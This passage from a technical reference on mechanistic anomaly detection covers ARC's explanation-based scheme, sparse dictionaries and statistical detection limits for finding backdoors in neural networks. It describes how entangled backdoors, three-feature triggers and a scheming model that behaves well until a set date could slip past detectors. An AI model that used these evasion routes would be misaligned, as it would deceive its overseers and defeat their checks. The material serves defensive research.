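### When the anomaly is a combination

If the two tasks were equivalent, a complete sparse code would also solve anomaly detection. It does when the anomaly is a separate feature, because the defender can list the features active on the new input and check whether any of them is absent from the trusted set.

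An entangled mechanism may not have a separate feature. Suppose a backdoor fires when two ordinary features are active together, such as a particular programming language and a particular city. Both features are normal and on the list. In Olah's example, an unusual combination of normal features is the innocent alternative to a backdoor, but here it triggers the backdoor.

Looking for new combinations of features doesn't help much. In the running example, a given pair of features is active together on one input in a million, so in a trusted set of a million inputs, about 37% of all pairs never occur. A new input with 100 active features has 4,950 pairs, of which roughly 1,800 will be new. Every ordinary input would therefore look anomalous, and the pair that triggers the backdoor would be just one of about 1,800 new pairs. Real features are correlated, which changes the numbers, but new combinations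 would still be common.

The defender needs to know which combinations the network acts on. If a later layer represents the result of combining the two features along its own direction, the defender can search that layer for it as a hidden feature. If the network spreads the result over directions that benign computations also use, even a perfect dictionary for every layer may not be enough, and the defender has to look at how the features interact.

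### Using a dictionary as a detector

In another LessWrong discussion, contributors asked whether dictionaries from sparse autoencoders help with anomaly detection in practice. One thought they were a bad fit because an autoencoder learns its dictionary from data, and the anomaly would have to be in that data already.

One reply is to look for inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs unusually badly, since a missing feature should leave an error. But another contributor doubted that a sparse autoencoder would do this any better than a dense one, which compresses the activations into fewer dimensions and has no sparsity penalty. If the sparse code is used only to reconstruct the activations, any bottleneck might work as well.

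Sparsity matters in the running example because activations vary about equally in all 4,096 dimensions, so a dense linear autoencoder with a narrower middle layer has to discard benign and hidden features alike. A sparse dictionary of all the benign features can rebuild every normal activation almost perfectly and fails only on the hidden feature. The defender can then find the hidden feature's direction from a single alarm by subtracting the benign features. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which gives dense autoencoders a better chance of detecting a hidden feature.

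The advantage depends heavily on how complete the dictionary is. The autoencoders in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* left 29% of the variance unexplained on realistic synthetic data. In the running example, that would leave an error with a squared length of about 29 on ordinary inputs, compared with 1 for the hidden feature. If the error is unrelated to the hidden direction, the cosine after one alarm rises only from 0.10 to 0.18. Reaching 0.95 would take about 290 alarms instead of 1,000. Decoding most of the superposition therefore helps modestly with a recurring anomaly and hardly at all with one that happens once.

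The contributor who had asked about dense autoencoders was more hopeful about two other uses of a dictionary. One was to train the autoencoder on all available data, including inputs that might contain anomalies, and then use the trusted set to learn which entries are normally active. This answers the objection that the anomaly must be in the data, if the anomaly is frequent enough for the autoencoder to learn an entry for it.

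The other proposal was to train only on normal data and look for unusual correlations between features, or for unusual circuits (groups of features that influence one another). This could in principle catch a backdoor that uses only familiar features. The contributor thought dictionaries had a decent chance of helping with anomaly detection if they turned out to be very useful for interpretability. But the contributor could also imagine dictionaries that are good for exploring a network by hand and whose features are the wrong units for detecting anomalies. The sceptic accepted that automated circuit-finding would catch some anomalies, but was unsure whether it would be weaker against anomalies designed by an adversary.

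## A proposal to test the whole computation against its normal explanation

Even a complete list of features may not expose a backdoor that two ordinary features trigger together. The Alignment Research Center's scheme for mechanistic anomaly detection checks whether a model produced an output for its normal reasons. Nobody has built such a detector for a large network, so the case for and against it is mostly theoretical.

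### Which reasons the defender can leave out

ARC begins with a simplified case. A behaviour, such as predicting that the diamond will appear on camera, can arise for any of N reasons, only one of which operates on a given input. Reason k produces the behaviour on a fraction pₖ of the trusted set. Some reasons are bad, such as tampering with the cameras, and the defender doesn't know which. The defender does know that bad reasons are rare on the trusted set, having prepared it carefully. The scheme has four steps:

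1. Explain the behaviour on the trusted set. Here this means finding the N reasons and their frequencies.
2. Choose a number ε larger than the share of the behaviour that all the bad reasons together produce there.
3. Admit every sub-explanation (a selection of the reasons) that still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour. A selection S qualifies if the pₖ in S add up to at least (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N).
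4. When the behaviour appears on a new input, find the admitted sub-explanation that accounts for the least of it. If that one fails to account for the behaviour, flag the input.

The selection containing all the good reasons and no bad ones always qualifies. The defender can't tell which selection that is, but step 4 looks for the worst case among all the qualifying selections. If tampering produced the behaviour on the new input, at least one of them fails to account for it, and the defender raises the alarm. In this idealised setting the scheme never misses a bad reason, but it can raise false alarms.

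Suppose 1,000 benign reasons each account for about 0.1% of the behaviour and tampering accounts for 0.01%. With ε = 0.05%, the defender can drop tampering from the explanation but can't drop any benign reason, so tampered inputs set off the alarm and normal ones don't. With ε = 0.2%, the defender can also drop any one benign reason. Every normal input then has an admitted sub-explanation that omits the one reason behind it, so the defender flags every input.

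To separate bad reasons cleanly from benign ones, ε has to be larger than the combined share of all bad reasons and smaller than the share of the rarest benign reason. A benign reason with a share of ε or less causes a false alarm whenever it operates. The false-alarm rate is the combined share of all such reasons, which could be large in a network with many rare features. To illustrate with an example made up for this report, suppose there are 100,000 benign reasons whose shares are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, roughly like word frequencies. At ε = 0.01%, about 40% of normal inputs would set off the alarm. At ε = 0.0001%, or one in a million, about 1.6% would.

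Lowering ε is safe only if bad reasons are that rare. A defender who checks n random examples and finds no tampering can be 95% confident that its frequency is below about 3/n. Justifying an ε of one in a million would therefore take about three million checks by people or tools that can recognise tampering.

Christiano gives an extreme case in which ε is one in a billion and the behaviour has a billion equally important causes, perhaps a billion types of object permanence. If the diamond appears safe because of "object permanence type 79927168", the defender can't distinguish this from tampering. He regards these false alarms as mild and manageable. One remedy is to use a smaller ε. The other is to have the AI propose a distribution of plans whose reasons occur about as often as they normally do. Dropping any one type would then lose only a billionth of the effect, whereas if all the plans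 relied on tampering, dropping tampering would lose the whole effect.

Mark Xu, then a researcher at ARC, described a simpler version in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. The defender lists every mechanism that operates on the trusted set, flags any other mechanism, and adds it to the list if it proves harmless. With a million trusted examples, Xu expected false alarms on about one input in a million, as long as new inputs come from the same distribution. That is a reasonable estimate for a single unseen mechanism. But with Christiano's billion equally common mechanisms, the defender would find at most 0.1% of them in a million examples, and about 99.9% of new inputs would use one that isn't on the list.

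Xu's estimate is more plausible if networks use a modest number of general mechanisms. In his example, a model that has learned to add uses the same algorithm on two numbers larger than any it has seen, and he would count that as the same mechanism. So the false-alarm rate depends heavily on how finely an explanation divides the computation.

### What an explanation would be

ARC acknowledges that real explanations won't separate into independent reasons so neatly. Its main candidate for a formal notion of explanation is the heuristic argument, which estimates a quantity by reasoning about its structure without proving the answer. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) builds such arguments on one default assumption, which is to estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y when nothing is known about how X and Y are related.

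They illustrate it with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so if the primality of a number n is independent of the primality of n + 2, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs. Known corrections raise this by about 30%. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, which is wrong because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. A heuristic argument can always be revised when somebody points out a connection it has missed.

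ARC wants an algorithm, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a formal expression and a set of arguments and returns a best guess at the expression's value. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of adding up the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information about the digits, the best guess is 20 × 4.5 = 90. An argument showing that the digit from √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and with an argument for every digit, the estimate is the true value, 78. Each argument changes its own part of the total, so the explanation can be divided in the way the ε rule needs.

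In a neural network, the parts could be statistical relationships. Xu imagines a camera and a scale that each report a diamond half the time. If they were independent, both would report one 25% of the time, but in this example they do so 50% of the time. The extra 25 percentage points are explained by a real diamond setting off both. ARC's working method, cumulant propagation, carries means, variances, covariances and higher-order statistics forward through the layers.

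There is still no full theory. The 2022 paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have and reports no known estimator with all six. The 2024 paper adds that an estimator should be unable to predict its own errors, but also finds obstacles to achieving a related form of accuracy efficiently.

Causal scrubbing, the other candidate, tests a hypothesis about which parts of a computation matter. The researcher replaces activations with ones from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as interchangeable, then checks whether the behaviour persists. ARC expected both approaches to have similar difficulties.

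Neither kind of explanation has to be readable. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, the Alignment Research Center hopes that an explanation for one behaviour of the language model GPT-3 would need no more parameters than the model's own 175 billion. No person could follow such an explanation, but a computer might find it by searching alongside the model's training. This hope is too simple, because an explanation can be larger than the system it describes. The rules of the Game of Life, in which patterns of cells evolve on a grid, fit into perhaps 200 bits, but explaining a regularity in it might require describing a pattern of 250 cells.

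### Does enumeration return by the back door?

The ε rule needs an explanation that divides into parts. ARC wants choosing a sub-explanation to be like picking terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that can accept or reject individual cases. If sub-explanations could be chosen as freely as classifiers, one could cover the entire trusted set and leave out only the new input, so the defender would flag every new input. But if the terms are features, finding all of them sounds very much like feature enumeration.

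The Alignment Research Center (ARC) concedes much of this. In the same post, ARC imagines a neuron that represents the model's belief that a person is in front of the camera. Finding that neuron would be the hard part of explaining why the model predicts a face. If a direction represents the belief instead, someone has to find that direction. ARC accepts that the plan "effectively requires interpretability progress". In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano says in reply to a comment that ARC wants an exhaustive, fine-grained understanding that captures all the structure a model has learned.

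Superposition can make the rule harder to apply. In the running example, suppose the behaviour is the reading along one fixed direction and the terms are the contributions of the 100,000 features. Each feature accounts for about 1/100,000 of the reading's variance on the trusted set, so the 100 or so features active on a given input account for only about 0.1%. Xu suggests requiring sub-explanations to cover 99.9% of the variance. The defender could then drop roughly all of the active features at once, which would leave an ordinary input unexplained. Dropping the five largest positive contributions would be enough to cancel a typical positive reading, and would remove only about 0.02% of the variance. If the features didn't overlap, the reading along a feature's direction would have only one term, which the defender couldn't drop.

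A coarser explanation avoids the problem by treating the features as independent and summarising their interference as noise with a standard deviation of 0.16. The defender has to keep this single term because it accounts for nearly all the variance. An ordinary reading fits the explanation, while a hidden feature's reading of 1 is about 6.4 standard deviations out. The defender needs only the total size of the interference, not a list of features. However, a harmful mechanism that moves the reading by less than the noise would also fit an explanation this coarse. A real output also depends on many such readings and on nonlinear steps between layers.

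There are other reasons explanation could be easier than enumeration. The terms in an explanation don't have to be features. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) who stresses that he is giving his own view, writes that many of ARC's methods add up terms with no expected correlation between them. He rejects checking one neuron at a time because deception would lie in how the components interact. An entangled mechanism also lies in these interactions, so a method that tracks them at least examines the relevant part of the computation.

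The search would also have a measurable goal, because with a formal definition of explanation, a computer could score a candidate by how much of the behaviour it accounts for. By contrast, nobody can tell when a dictionary is complete. The defender needs to explain only the behaviours that matter. In *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (October 2024), the Alignment Research Center expects that high-quality explanations of everything a model does will be out of reach, and proposes concentrating on behaviour that could be catastrophic.

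So under this scheme people don't need to inspect a list of features, but much of the work of finding the network's structure remains. How much depends on how coarse an explanation can be while still separating the harmful mechanism from the benign ones. Nobody has worked that out for a trained network.

### New behaviour that happens to be good

Christiano is more worried about false alarms when the AI has to do something new, such as defending the diamond in a way that never occurs in the trusted set. He has three replies. An AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could still do superhuman work. In some applications, such as catching a model that only pretends to be aligned, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation for people to review. The reply he considers most important is that a second sensor could help pick out the event people care about.

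Suppose a pressure plate also monitors the diamond. The behaviour to explain is now that the camera and the plate both report that the diamond is safe. The defender applies the ε rule as before, but also requires a sub-explanation to account for each sensor's report separately on the new input. The question is whether a sub-explanation can do this while failing to account for both reports together.

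The defender can flag tampering because one sub-explanation includes tampering's effect on the camera and its effect on the plate, but omits the correlation that tampering creates between them. Omitting the correlation barely weakens the explanation of the trusted set, where joint tampering hardly ever happens. The same omission isn't possible with a novel defence. To account for either report, the sub-explanation has to include that the defence kept the diamond safe, and to account for the trusted set, it has to include that a safe diamond makes both sensors agree. Together these explain the joint report, so the defender raises no alarm.

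Xu sums up the aim as a diamond that appears on camera "for the normal reason" but is there "for any reason". In his example, an AI chooses among five levers that cost a dollar each. The first three build a wall that stops the thief, while the fourth and fifth each switch on one sensor. A search for the cheapest way to make both sensors report a diamond will choose levers four and five, and the two-sensor rule should reject that plan. Christiano thought the approach plausible for simple explanations but had mostly set it aside until the details of explanation were clearer.

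David Matolcsi, who used to work on this agenda at ARC, is much less hopeful in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. He imagines thieves who attack with nanobots and an AI that defends the diamond with its own nanobots, although the trusted set contains no nanobots. He finds it hard to believe that any boundary would put this defense on the normal side and tampering on the abnormal side. Others at ARC agreed that such extreme cases would cause false alarms, but he suspects that even a slightly different drill would cause one. He also doubts that the disagreement is meaningful while nobody has anything close to a working algorithm.

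He also examines a later idea, that tampering can be recognised because it looks incoherent when half-finished. If the AI tampers with two cameras and the defender deletes half of the AI's actions, one camera may show the diamond and the other an empty vault. Deleting half of an honest defence might lose the diamond, but the cameras should still agree. The idea fails if a thief is also tampering with the cameras and the AI is protecting them, because deleting half of the AI's actions then leaves one camera accurate and the other compromised. It may also miss an AI that hires people to do the tampering, since half of that plan might produce no tampering. Matolcsi likes the idea but sees little connection between it and heuristic explanations.

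ARC sometimes avoids the question of novelty by assuming a slow, trusted model and defining an anomaly as any disagreement between it and a faster, untrusted one. The detector has to spot disagreements without running the slow model. Matolcsi doubts this helps much. In his example, the trusted model is an exhaustive search through chess moves and the untrusted one is a strong neural network. They often choose the same move, but he can't imagine how to match the network's activations to steps of the search.

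### A model with the same motive throughout

A model might behave well on the trusted set only because this serves a hidden aim, and later behave badly for the same reason. Filan raised a version of this problem with Xu. In his example, an AI plans to be helpful until day 50 and then seize power, and every morning it checks the date and acts on the plan. Filan asked why day 50 would involve a new mechanism.

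Xu answered that an explanation of the AI's good behaviour has to include that the check always gave the same result on the trusted set. That stops being true on day 50. The ε rule supports him. The branch of the computation that seizes power never runs on the trusted set, so the defender can drop it without making the explanation worse there, and the remaining explanation can't account for what happens on day 50. Christiano makes a similar argument about a model that predicts accurately only to avoid being shut down. On the trusted set, the model always decides to be honest, so its answers vary because its beliefs vary. When it starts to lie, they vary because of its strategy.

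This reply works only if the explanation includes details as small as the date check, but such details also cause false alarms. Xu acknowledged that a model trained entirely before 2024 could set off the alarm just by reading the new date.

Matolcsi sees no reason to assume that there is a right level of detail for defining the usual reason. Too narrow a definition produces constant false alarms. Under a broad one, a scheming model acts for the same reason before and after the betrayal, because it always does whatever helps it gain power. The model might also have committed small acts of sabotage during training that nobody noticed. In terms of the ε rule, if those acts use the same mechanism as the later betrayal and account for more than ε of the behaviour, the defender can no longer be sure of dropping that mechanism.

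### ARC's programme in 2026

In October 2024, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) still described mechanistic anomaly detection as its most promising way to tell mechanisms apart. By June 2026, it had become an optional part of the plan. Winer says it is "mostly on the back burner" and that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for one. He can't say how it would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either, although many of his colleagues are still optimistic.

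ARC now concentrates on estimating what a network will do from its weights. In its Matching Sampling Principle, ARC conjectures that for any network architecture, some method of estimating from the weights is on average at least as good as running the network on random inputs. For simple networks with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve, ARC has an algorithm that computes the average output more efficiently than sampling. ARC eventually aims to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, including in situations that never appear in testing, and to train the model to lower that estimate.

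Christiano, who returned as ARC's executive director in 2026, describes two bets in *Returning to ARC*. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour by training, and he gives this less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives at about 10%. ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard.

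The shift in focus leaves the original vault problem unsolved. Christiano expects that a good estimator could estimate how likely an investigation of an incident would be to find something horribly wrong, and that this probability would jump if the model began to seize power. But a takeover that no investigation could uncover wouldn't change the estimate. For that case, he says, ARC would have to return to studying the causes behind what people observe, which it hasn't worked on much recently because it expects finding explanations to be the bottleneck. Matolcsi's greatest worry, which is close to what Winer admits, is that nobody knows what the algorithms would look like, whatever the theoretical obstacles.

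## Statistical theory: how large a trace must be to be seen

ARC's scheme is still a proposal, but a defender can already flag inputs whose activations look unusual. The extreme version of Olah's worry about such detectors is that a harmful mechanism entangled with benign features changes the activations too little to cross any threshold a defender could set. Decades of statistical research on similar problems suggest that this is true only in some cases, depending on how much the defender knows about where to look.

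Lowering a detector's cutoff catches more anomalies but raises more false alarms. The calculations in this section, which are original to this reference unless a source is named, allow 1 false alarm in 10,000 normal inputs. They use the running example, where interference along any direction has a standard deviation of about 0.16 and the hidden feature adds 1, a shift of 6.4 standard deviations. They assume the interference is Gaussian (follows a bell curve) and equally strong in every direction. A detector's threshold here is the size of the shift it catches half the time.

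### What a list of directions is worth

Suppose the defender knows the hidden feature's direction and uses a probe. If its readings are Gaussian, a threshold 3.7 standard deviations above the mean gives a false alarm about once in 10,000 readings.

Now suppose the defender has a list of 100,000 candidate directions that are quiet on normal inputs, one of which belongs to the hidden feature. The defender checks every direction and flags the input if any reading is too high. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1 in 10,000, each direction's false-alarm rate can be only 1 in a billion, which raises the threshold to about 6.0. The threshold rises only slowly as the list grows, and would be about 7.3 with a billion candidates.

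A defender without a list needs an omnibus test. Dividing the activations by 0.16 gives each of the 4,096 coordinates a standard deviation of 1, and the sum of their squares is then the squared Mahalanobis distance in this idealised layer. On normal inputs, this sum has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096), or about 90.5, and it exceeds 4,441 once in 10,000 times. A shift of δ standard deviations in any direction adds about δ² to the sum. Raising the sum from its mean to 4,441 requires a δ² of about 345, so the threshold for δ is about 18.6.

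| Detector | Threshold | Chance of catching the hidden feature |
|---|---|---|
| Probe along the known direction | 3.7 | 99.6% |
| Scan of 100,000 listed directions | 6.0 | 66% |
| Omnibus test in 4,096 dimensions | 18.6 | 0.06% |

The hidden feature's strength of 6.4 passes the first two thresholds but falls far short of the third. Not enumerating the features raises the defender's threshold from 6.0 to 18.6. Without a list, the defender would catch the hidden feature half the time only if it were 2.9 times as strong as an ordinary one.

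The omnibus score ranks a random input with the hidden feature above a random normal input about 62% of the time. This figure, called the AUROC, is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect detector, so the score does contain some information. But it is of little use to a defender who can tolerate only a few false alarms.

A cleverer omnibus test wouldn't close the gap. In *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010) explain that summing the squared readings is the best possible test in the worst case, when the noise is Gaussian and the defender knows only the total size of the shift. They also show that the gap is general. When only one of p independent readings may have shifted, the sum of squares needs a shift of about p to the power 1/4 to detect it, while checking the largest reading needs only about √(2 ln p).

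Their results also apply to overlapping directions. If most pairs overlap very little, the threshold for someone with the full list is nearly the same as for directions at right angles, even when there are many more directions than dimensions. This condition is asymptotic, so it's hard to say whether a particular layer meets it. Still, the result suggests that superposition by itself raises the threshold only a little for a defender with a complete list. The threshold for the sum of squares depends on the number of directions or the number of dimensions, whichever is smaller. Going from 100,000 stored features to a million would therefore leave the omnibus threshold at 18.6, as long as about 100 were still active at a time.

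### Where superposition does its damage

Superposition matters for anomaly detection because it fills up the directions in which normal activations vary least, even though adding more features to an already full layer makes no difference. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) points out that the Mahalanobis distance gives these directions the most weight.

Suppose the layer stored only 3,000 features, fewer than its 4,096 dimensions. Normal activations would then lie in a 3,000-dimensional subspace. A hidden feature in a random direction would have about 27% of its squared length in the remaining 1,096 dimensions, where normal activations are always zero, so the defender would spot it immediately. With 100,000 features in random directions, even the direction in which normal activations vary least has about 64% of the average variance, so there is no longer a near-empty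 direction where the hidden feature would stand out.

The Gaussian assumption also makes the omnibus test look better than it is. Each active feature, benign or hidden, adds about 41 to the score, so the score roughly measures how many features are active. Normal inputs have about 100 active features, give or take 10, and the hidden feature adds one more. Allowing for the variation among normal inputs raises the omnibus threshold from 18.6 to about 40.

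The underlying difficulty is that the defender doesn't know how noisy a given input should be. *Detection boundary in sparse regression* (Ingster, Tsybakov and Verzelen, 2010) compares detection with and without knowledge of the noise level, for k signals hidden among p possible directions and n measurements. Not knowing the noise level makes detection no harder when k ln p is much smaller than √n, but the signal must be much stronger when k ln p is much larger. For one hidden feature, 100,000 directions and 4,096 dimensions, k ln p is 11.5 and √n is 64. By this guide, a scan should still work well when inputs differ in how many features they activate, while the sum of squares works less well.

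### Testing fewer directions

An omnibus test is more sensitive when it covers fewer directions. Suppose only about 30 directions in the layer affect the output the defender cares about. Testing those alone lowers the threshold to about 6.2, so the test would catch the hidden feature at 6.4 slightly more than half the time. This is almost as good as scanning a list of 100,000 directions, and it doesn't require the list.

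This works only if the hidden feature lies within those 30 directions. A random direction has only 30/4,096 of its squared length there, which would cut the shift from 6.4 to about 0.55. Later layers are nonlinear, so they may use different directions when a backdoor is active than they use on normal inputs. This weakens the argument that the feature must lie within the 30 directions because it can affect the output only through directions that later layers use.

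Some choice of this kind is unavoidable. *New Tests of Uniformity on the Compact Classical Groups* (2016) cites a result by the statistician Janssen that any general test of whether data fit a distribution has poor power against small departures, except possibly in a finite number of directions. A test that spreads its sensitivity evenly over all directions is therefore weak at detecting small departures in any of them.

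Image classifiers provide some evidence of how much choosing the right components helps. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, used the Mahalanobis distance to detect unfamiliar images from the activations of four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Keeping only the most useful components of the activations (between 32 and 256) raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For two of the four classifiers, this accounted for nearly all the possible improvement.

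But Li and colleagues chose the components using the unfamiliar images themselves. For one classifier, they took the 32 components that worked best on one set of unfamiliar images and tried them on two others, and detection got worse. A defender who hasn't seen the anomaly therefore can't count on choosing the right components. Standard corrections, which use only normal data, didn't solve the problem either.

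They also found cases where no choice of directions would have worked, because the classifier hadn't learned anything that distinguished the unfamiliar images. A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs and cats very similar activations, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. This limit has nothing to do with superposition. It also matters less for backdoors, since a network has to represent a trigger somehow to respond to it.

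### Combining inputs

A defender who has n inputs known to share the anomaly can average them, which increases the shift from 6.4 to 6.4√n standard deviations. Nine inputs are enough, because they give a shift of 19.2, which is above the omnibus threshold. This assumes the inputs have nothing else unusual in common.

Variation in how many features are active could spoil this calculation. The defender can avoid this by comparing the nine inputs with one another and leaving out each input's product with itself, which is where the variation enters. Ingster and colleagues use a statistic of this kind. In the running example, two inputs that share the hidden feature have an inner product about 1 higher than usual, against noise of about 1.6. Nine inputs make 36 pairs, and averaging over them reduces the noise to about 0.27. The shared feature is then about 3.75 standard deviations above normal,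 just past the threshold of 3.7 set by the false-alarm rate.

At that point the defender still knows very little about what the inputs share. The formula for averaged alarms gives the average of nine a cosine of only about 0.29 with the hidden direction. So the defender can be fairly sure that something is there well before identifying it. This supports the contributor who disagreed with Olah.

Detecting something often takes less data than describing it. *Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Multinomials* (2017) considers data that fall into d categories. Estimating how common the categories are takes a number of samples proportional to d, but checking whether they match a given distribution takes a number proportional only to √d, even though most categories may never appear in the sample. *Detecting a Vector Based on Linear Measurements* (2011) finds a larger gap in a setting that resembles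 superposition, where a few measurements mix many possible signals together. A single measurement may reveal that some signal is present, but working out which S signals are present takes at least S measurements, however strong the signals are. That result assumes that normal data contain no signal at all, and detection is much harder in a layer where 100 benign features are active.

The defender's batch will usually mix normal and anomalous inputs. If 1% of the inputs contain the hidden feature, the average shifts by only 0.064 standard deviations of a single input. For the omnibus test, 0.064√n must then reach 18.6, which takes about 84,000 inputs, about 840 of them containing the feature. The required number of inputs grows with the inverse square of the proportion, so at 0.1% the defender would need about 8.4 million.

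These figures assume that benign features are as common in the stream as in the trusted set, but users' interests change. If the frequency of each feature drifted randomly by about 3% of its value, the average would move as far as the hidden feature moves it at 1%. A defender watching for small shifts in a large stream would probably spend most of their time investigating changes of topic.

### Signals too weak to flag one at a time

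Combining inputs also helps when the defender knows the direction but the mechanism shifts each reading too little for a probe to detect it from a single input. Suppose 1,000 of a million inputs are anomalous, and each anomalous reading shifts by 2 standard deviations. With the threshold at 3.7 standard deviations, the defender gets about 100 false alarms and 43 real ones. Most alarms are false, but the total of 143 is more than four standard deviations above the 100 expected by chance. The defender therefore has good evidence that some inputs are anomalous but can't tell which ones.

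A method called higher criticism makes this idea systematic. It measures how far the number of significant results exceeds the number expected by chance at many significance levels, and keeps the largest excess. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told a story about a young researcher who runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, simulated the case above, with a million readings, one in a thousand of them shifted by 2. They ran 100 simulations with the shifted readings and 100 without, and the two sets of scores were well separated.

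There is a limit to how far this can go, which Ingster worked out and Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, describe. Suppose that a fraction n^(−β) of n readings are anomalous, and write the size of their shift as √(2r ln n). For very large n, detection is possible if r is greater than

β − 1/2, when β is between 1/2 and 3/4, or

(1 − √(1 − β))², when β is between 3/4 and 1.

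If r is below the boundary, no test does much better than guessing. Higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the boundary, and using it does not require knowing how rare or strong the anomalies are.

With 100 anomalous inputs in a million, β is 2/3 and the boundary lies at a shift of about 2.1 standard deviations. The highest of a million normal readings would typically be near 5 standard deviations above the mean, so few if any of the anomalous readings would stand out individually. The formula describes the limit of very large n, and with a million readings the defender would need a somewhat larger shift. The boundary still gives one precise sense in which a small change can fall below any threshold. The boundary depends on how rare the anomaly is, and superposition affects it only by adding to the noise.

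### When the mechanism adds no new direction

The analysis so far assumes that the hidden mechanism has its own direction, but the backdoor that fires when a particular programming language and a particular city appear together has none, at least in the layer that represents those two features. The activations there match those for any harmless input with the same features, so the shift is zero and the extreme version of Olah's worry is true for that layer.

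Even if the pair never occurred in the trusted set, it would not stand out. Each pair occurs on only 1 input in a million, so an ordinary input still contains about 1,800 new pairs after a million trusted inputs. That number varies by several hundred from one input to the next, mainly because some inputs activate more features than others, so one more new pair makes no visible difference.

A larger trusted set would reduce false alarms in this idealised layer. After about 18 million inputs, only 1 ordinary input in 10,000 would contain a new pair. By then, however, the trigger pair would have appeared about 18 times, unless somebody had removed the inputs containing it, and the test would treat it as normal. But the backdoor would have fired each time, giving the defender about 18 chances to notice some harm. An attacker could avoid all this by using three features instead of two. Reaching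 the same false-alarm rate for triples would take about 21 billion trusted inputs.

Learning theory has related results on out-of-distribution detection, the general problem of recognising data from a new source. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that perfect detection is impossible in general if normal and new data can look the same, and proves that it isn't always learnable even when the two never look the same. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) also proves several impossibility theorems, but finds that the conditions behind some of them may not hold in practice. The theorems don't rule out a useful detector, but they mean that its success will depend on assumptions about what anomalies look like, and an attacker will try to violate those assumptions.

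### What an effect on the output guarantees

A defender can reply that if a backdoor changes the output, it must change some activation along the way, even when the features that trigger it are ordinary.

This reply is correct and can be quantified. Let L be the sensitivity of the later layers, meaning the largest factor by which they can magnify a change in the activations. To change the output by Δ, the mechanism must change the activations by at least Δ/L. Suppose a backdoor has to move some output score by 10. If L is 5, the activations have to move by at least 2, or 12.8 standard deviations of the interference. If L is 100, a change of 0.1 could be enough, or only 0.64 standard deviations. In this example, the change is guaranteed to exceed a probe's threshold only if L is below about 17, and the omnibus threshold only if L is below about 3.4.

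However, a very sensitive network also creates problems for the attacker. If the later layers magnify changes along the backdoor's direction by 100, they also magnify the interference along it. Interference alone would produce a reading of 0.1 and trigger the backdoor on about a quarter of normal inputs. To trigger on only 1 in 10,000 normal inputs, a backdoor that depends on one direction in one layer needs a shift of about 3.7 standard deviations. For one in a billion, it needs 6.0. The probe and the scan have the same thresholds, because the network has to distinguish the signal from the same noise.

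A nonlinear step in the network doesn't change this much. Shi and colleagues explain that such a step can suppress small interference but also shrinks the real signals. It can't separate a signal from interference of the same size along the same direction. So a reliable backdoor of this simple kind leaves a trace that a defender who knew the right direction would see, and the difficulty is finding that direction.

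The argument weakens if the mechanism is more complicated. A backdoor could collect its signal from many places, such as several words of the input. Sixteen independent readings that each shift by 1.6 standard deviations combine to give a shift of 6.4 standard deviations, though a probe at any one place would usually miss the signal. The network might also use what it represents along other directions to cancel some of the interference, which would let it work with a weaker signal than a simple probe needs. A defender could copy either method, but only after learning how the mechanism works.

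An entangled mechanism can also hide when it changes the activations by a large amount. Suppose the backdoor switches on an ordinary feature that is already active on 1 in 1,000 normal inputs. The activations change by 1, which is 6.4 standard deviations of the interference. But a probe along that direction would also flag every normal input with the feature, producing ten times as many false alarms as the defender allows. The change is large relative to what the activations would have been without the backdoor, which the defender never sees. The feature is unusual because it is active in this context, so the defender has to examine what activated it.

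Finally, the guarantee does not cover cases where the output stays the same. In Christiano's vault example, the predicted picture is the same before and after the robbery, so there may be no Δ.

### Benign features the trusted set never showed

Some benign features are too rare to occur in the trusted set, so a detector that could pick up single unfamiliar features would flag them when they first appeared. Suppose the running example also had a million rare benign features, each as strong as the hidden harmful feature and active on one input in a million. On average, they would add only one active feature to each input. After a million trusted inputs, about 37% of them would still be unseen, and about 31% of new inputs would contain at least one of these unseen features, which would be as unfamiliar to the detector as the harmful one.

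A defender can estimate this rate without knowing how common any feature is. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the method to work by Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. They wanted to know the missing mass, the total probability of everything that hasn't appeared in a sample. Their estimate is the number of things that appeared exactly once, divided by the sample size.

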